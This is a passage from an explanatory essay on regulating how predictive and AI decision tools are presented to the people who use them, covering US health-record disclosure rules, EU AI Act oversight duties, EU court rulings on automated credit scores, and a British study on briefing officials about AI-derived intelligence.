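That gap matters most for badly calibrated tools. An overconfident model gives the alternatives probabilities that are too low, so its developer will more often conclude that they are highly improbable and that showing one answer is justified. FDA could keep the benefit of the change by asking developers to test how often the diagnoses they leave out are correct.

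### Facts about the model in health records

A second American rule, published in January 2024 by the federal health department's technology office, requires certified patient-record software to provide "source attributes" for the predictive tools its developer supplies. The 31 attributes are facts about a tool, including its purpose, its inputs, the uses its developers warn against, how they checked it for fairness, and how well it performs. Since the start of 2025, the software has had to let users open plain-language descriptions of these facts. Developers need to report some facts, such as results on outside data, only if they have them.

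A page behind a link can meet this requirement, even if no doctor ever opens it. Such a page mostly describes the model, so a doctor could learn from it that the pneumonia tool uses a blood test, but not that this patient's result is missing.

The page may be more useful to a hospital committee choosing which tools to buy or switch on. The committee can spend an afternoon reading it and ask the supplier about gaps, so making the page available may be enough for this purpose.

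In December 2025 the department proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider cut in regulation, and took comments until late February 2026. The existing duties remain unless a final rule removes them. If doctors rarely open the page, that would be a weak reason to drop the requirement, because the committee would lose the information too.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them. Under Article 13, providers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply clear instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

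Those instructions could include a warning that the pneumonia tool's scores are too high for patients on a heart ward. But the instructions go to the deployer, which is the hospital, so the warning could stay in the purchasing department's files while doctors see a score of "80%" without it.

Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, including through a suitable interface. As far as appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for people to act on. A separate article requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

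Making overseers aware of automation bias is a weak protection if the review cited earlier was right that training and instructions can't prevent it. A supplier could add a banner saying "Do not rely on this tool alone" and change very little. Requiring effective oversight is more promising, since a regulator could ask for evidence that overseers catch errors. It isn't yet clear how much evidence regulators will demand.

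For systems that identify people at a distance, usually by their faces, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can make exceptions for police and border authorities. The other rules make checking possible but don't require it. Even with this requirement, the second person may still defer to the same high similarity score.

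None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

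### When a score is itself the decision

EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, it must provide safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human step in.

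In 2023 the EU Court of Justice considered how this applies to SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked for an explanation, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it had only supplied a score and the lender had made the decision.

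The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant's score was low. Under SCHUFA's argument, the company would not have had to explain the score to applicants, even though it could and the lender usually couldn't.

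This test depends on what the lender does with the score. If a bank's staff could open each applicant's full file but left the files unopened and rejected 98% of people with low scores, having access to the files would be a poor defence. Workers in Allegheny County, where EU law doesn't apply, declined to investigate about a third of the families with the mandatory label, so it would be harder to argue that the score had made their decisions.

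The court set no percentage, and agreement alone doesn't show that staff simply deferred to the score, since careful staff might reject the same 98% after reading every file if the score is accurate. A bank could support its case with records showing that staff opened the files and why they changed their minds. It is also unsettled whether the ruling extends to a doctor who nearly always accepts a diagnostic tool's answer, because the case concerned one company's score and another company's contract.

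### What a useful explanation contains

In 2025 the same court considered what organisations must explain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found she wasn't creditworthy enough. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into that result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome, for example that she would have passed if she had moved house less often.

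If the company claims that part of the answer is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person can see.

A company can't meet its duty to explain a result by publishing hundreds of pages and leaving the person to search them. The explanation must also help her challenge the result. For example, if she learns that a recent move lowered her score but she hasn't moved in ten years, she knows the score is based on an error.

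But the right belongs to the person whom the company scored, and she has to ask. It might have helped the Dutch parents who wanted to know what was wrong with their benefit applications, though it wouldn't give the civil servant reviewing those applications any reasons on screen. The duty to explain is also clearest for automated decisions, so an organisation whose staff properly review each case may have to explain less about the score.

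### How much detail senior officials need

Intelligence analysts also have to decide what to pass on, but they work mainly to professional standards. The Iraq war strongly influenced those standards in Britain. In 2004 an official review by Lord Butler found that several key judgements made before the war didn't properly reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them.

Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, studied how analysts should tell senior officials about intelligence produced with AI. They work with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and two parts of the British intelligence community commissioned the study. The researchers consulted 30 analysts and officials in interviews and focus groups, then ran an exercise with 16 senior officials. The exercise used an invented election threat and made-up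 results from a plausible AI system.

Only a minority of the 16 officials asked for more technical detail, such as the system's record, how its developers trained it, and how well it did in tests. Those with technical knowledge led the conversation, which left others out of parts of it. One participant said, "I know so little about AI", and didn't feel confident enough to decide. All 16 were uneasy about results that nobody could interpret, and wanted other evidence to support them.

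Hughes and colleagues recommend writing the main assessment so that people without technical knowledge can understand it, and making a technical annex available on request. They also recommend short, optional expert briefings just before important decisions. In a briefing, an official can ask questions without knowing which page of the annex to open. But both depend on officials choosing to use them, and the person who knows least about AI may be the least likely to ask.

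They also propose reducing the technical information in stages. Analysts would start with several measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, and condense them into the model's accuracy and its past consistency. They would then combine these two into one rating of "statistical confidence", which would help them choose the standard British terms for likelihood and for confidence in the analysis. Like the American intelligence directive, the British terms keep likelihood and confidence separate.

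Like other single scores, the combined rating can hide differences that matter. A very accurate but erratic model could get the same rating as a less accurate but steady one, and an official might want to treat them differently. The risk is smaller than for the doctor, because the official gets the model's results through an analyst. The analyst remains responsible for examining the technical measures and should include any serious limitation in the assessment. If she is too busy to look at them, the official receives a confident judgement with no sign that she skipped the check.

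Hughes and colleagues tested what made officials comfortable, but didn't measure whether their decisions improved. The exercise can't show that the layered approach works, because it had only 16 participants, who knew researchers were watching, and it didn't compare layouts or have a right answer to score decisions against. It does show that the same technical detail can reassure one senior official and leave another unable to take part in the discussion.
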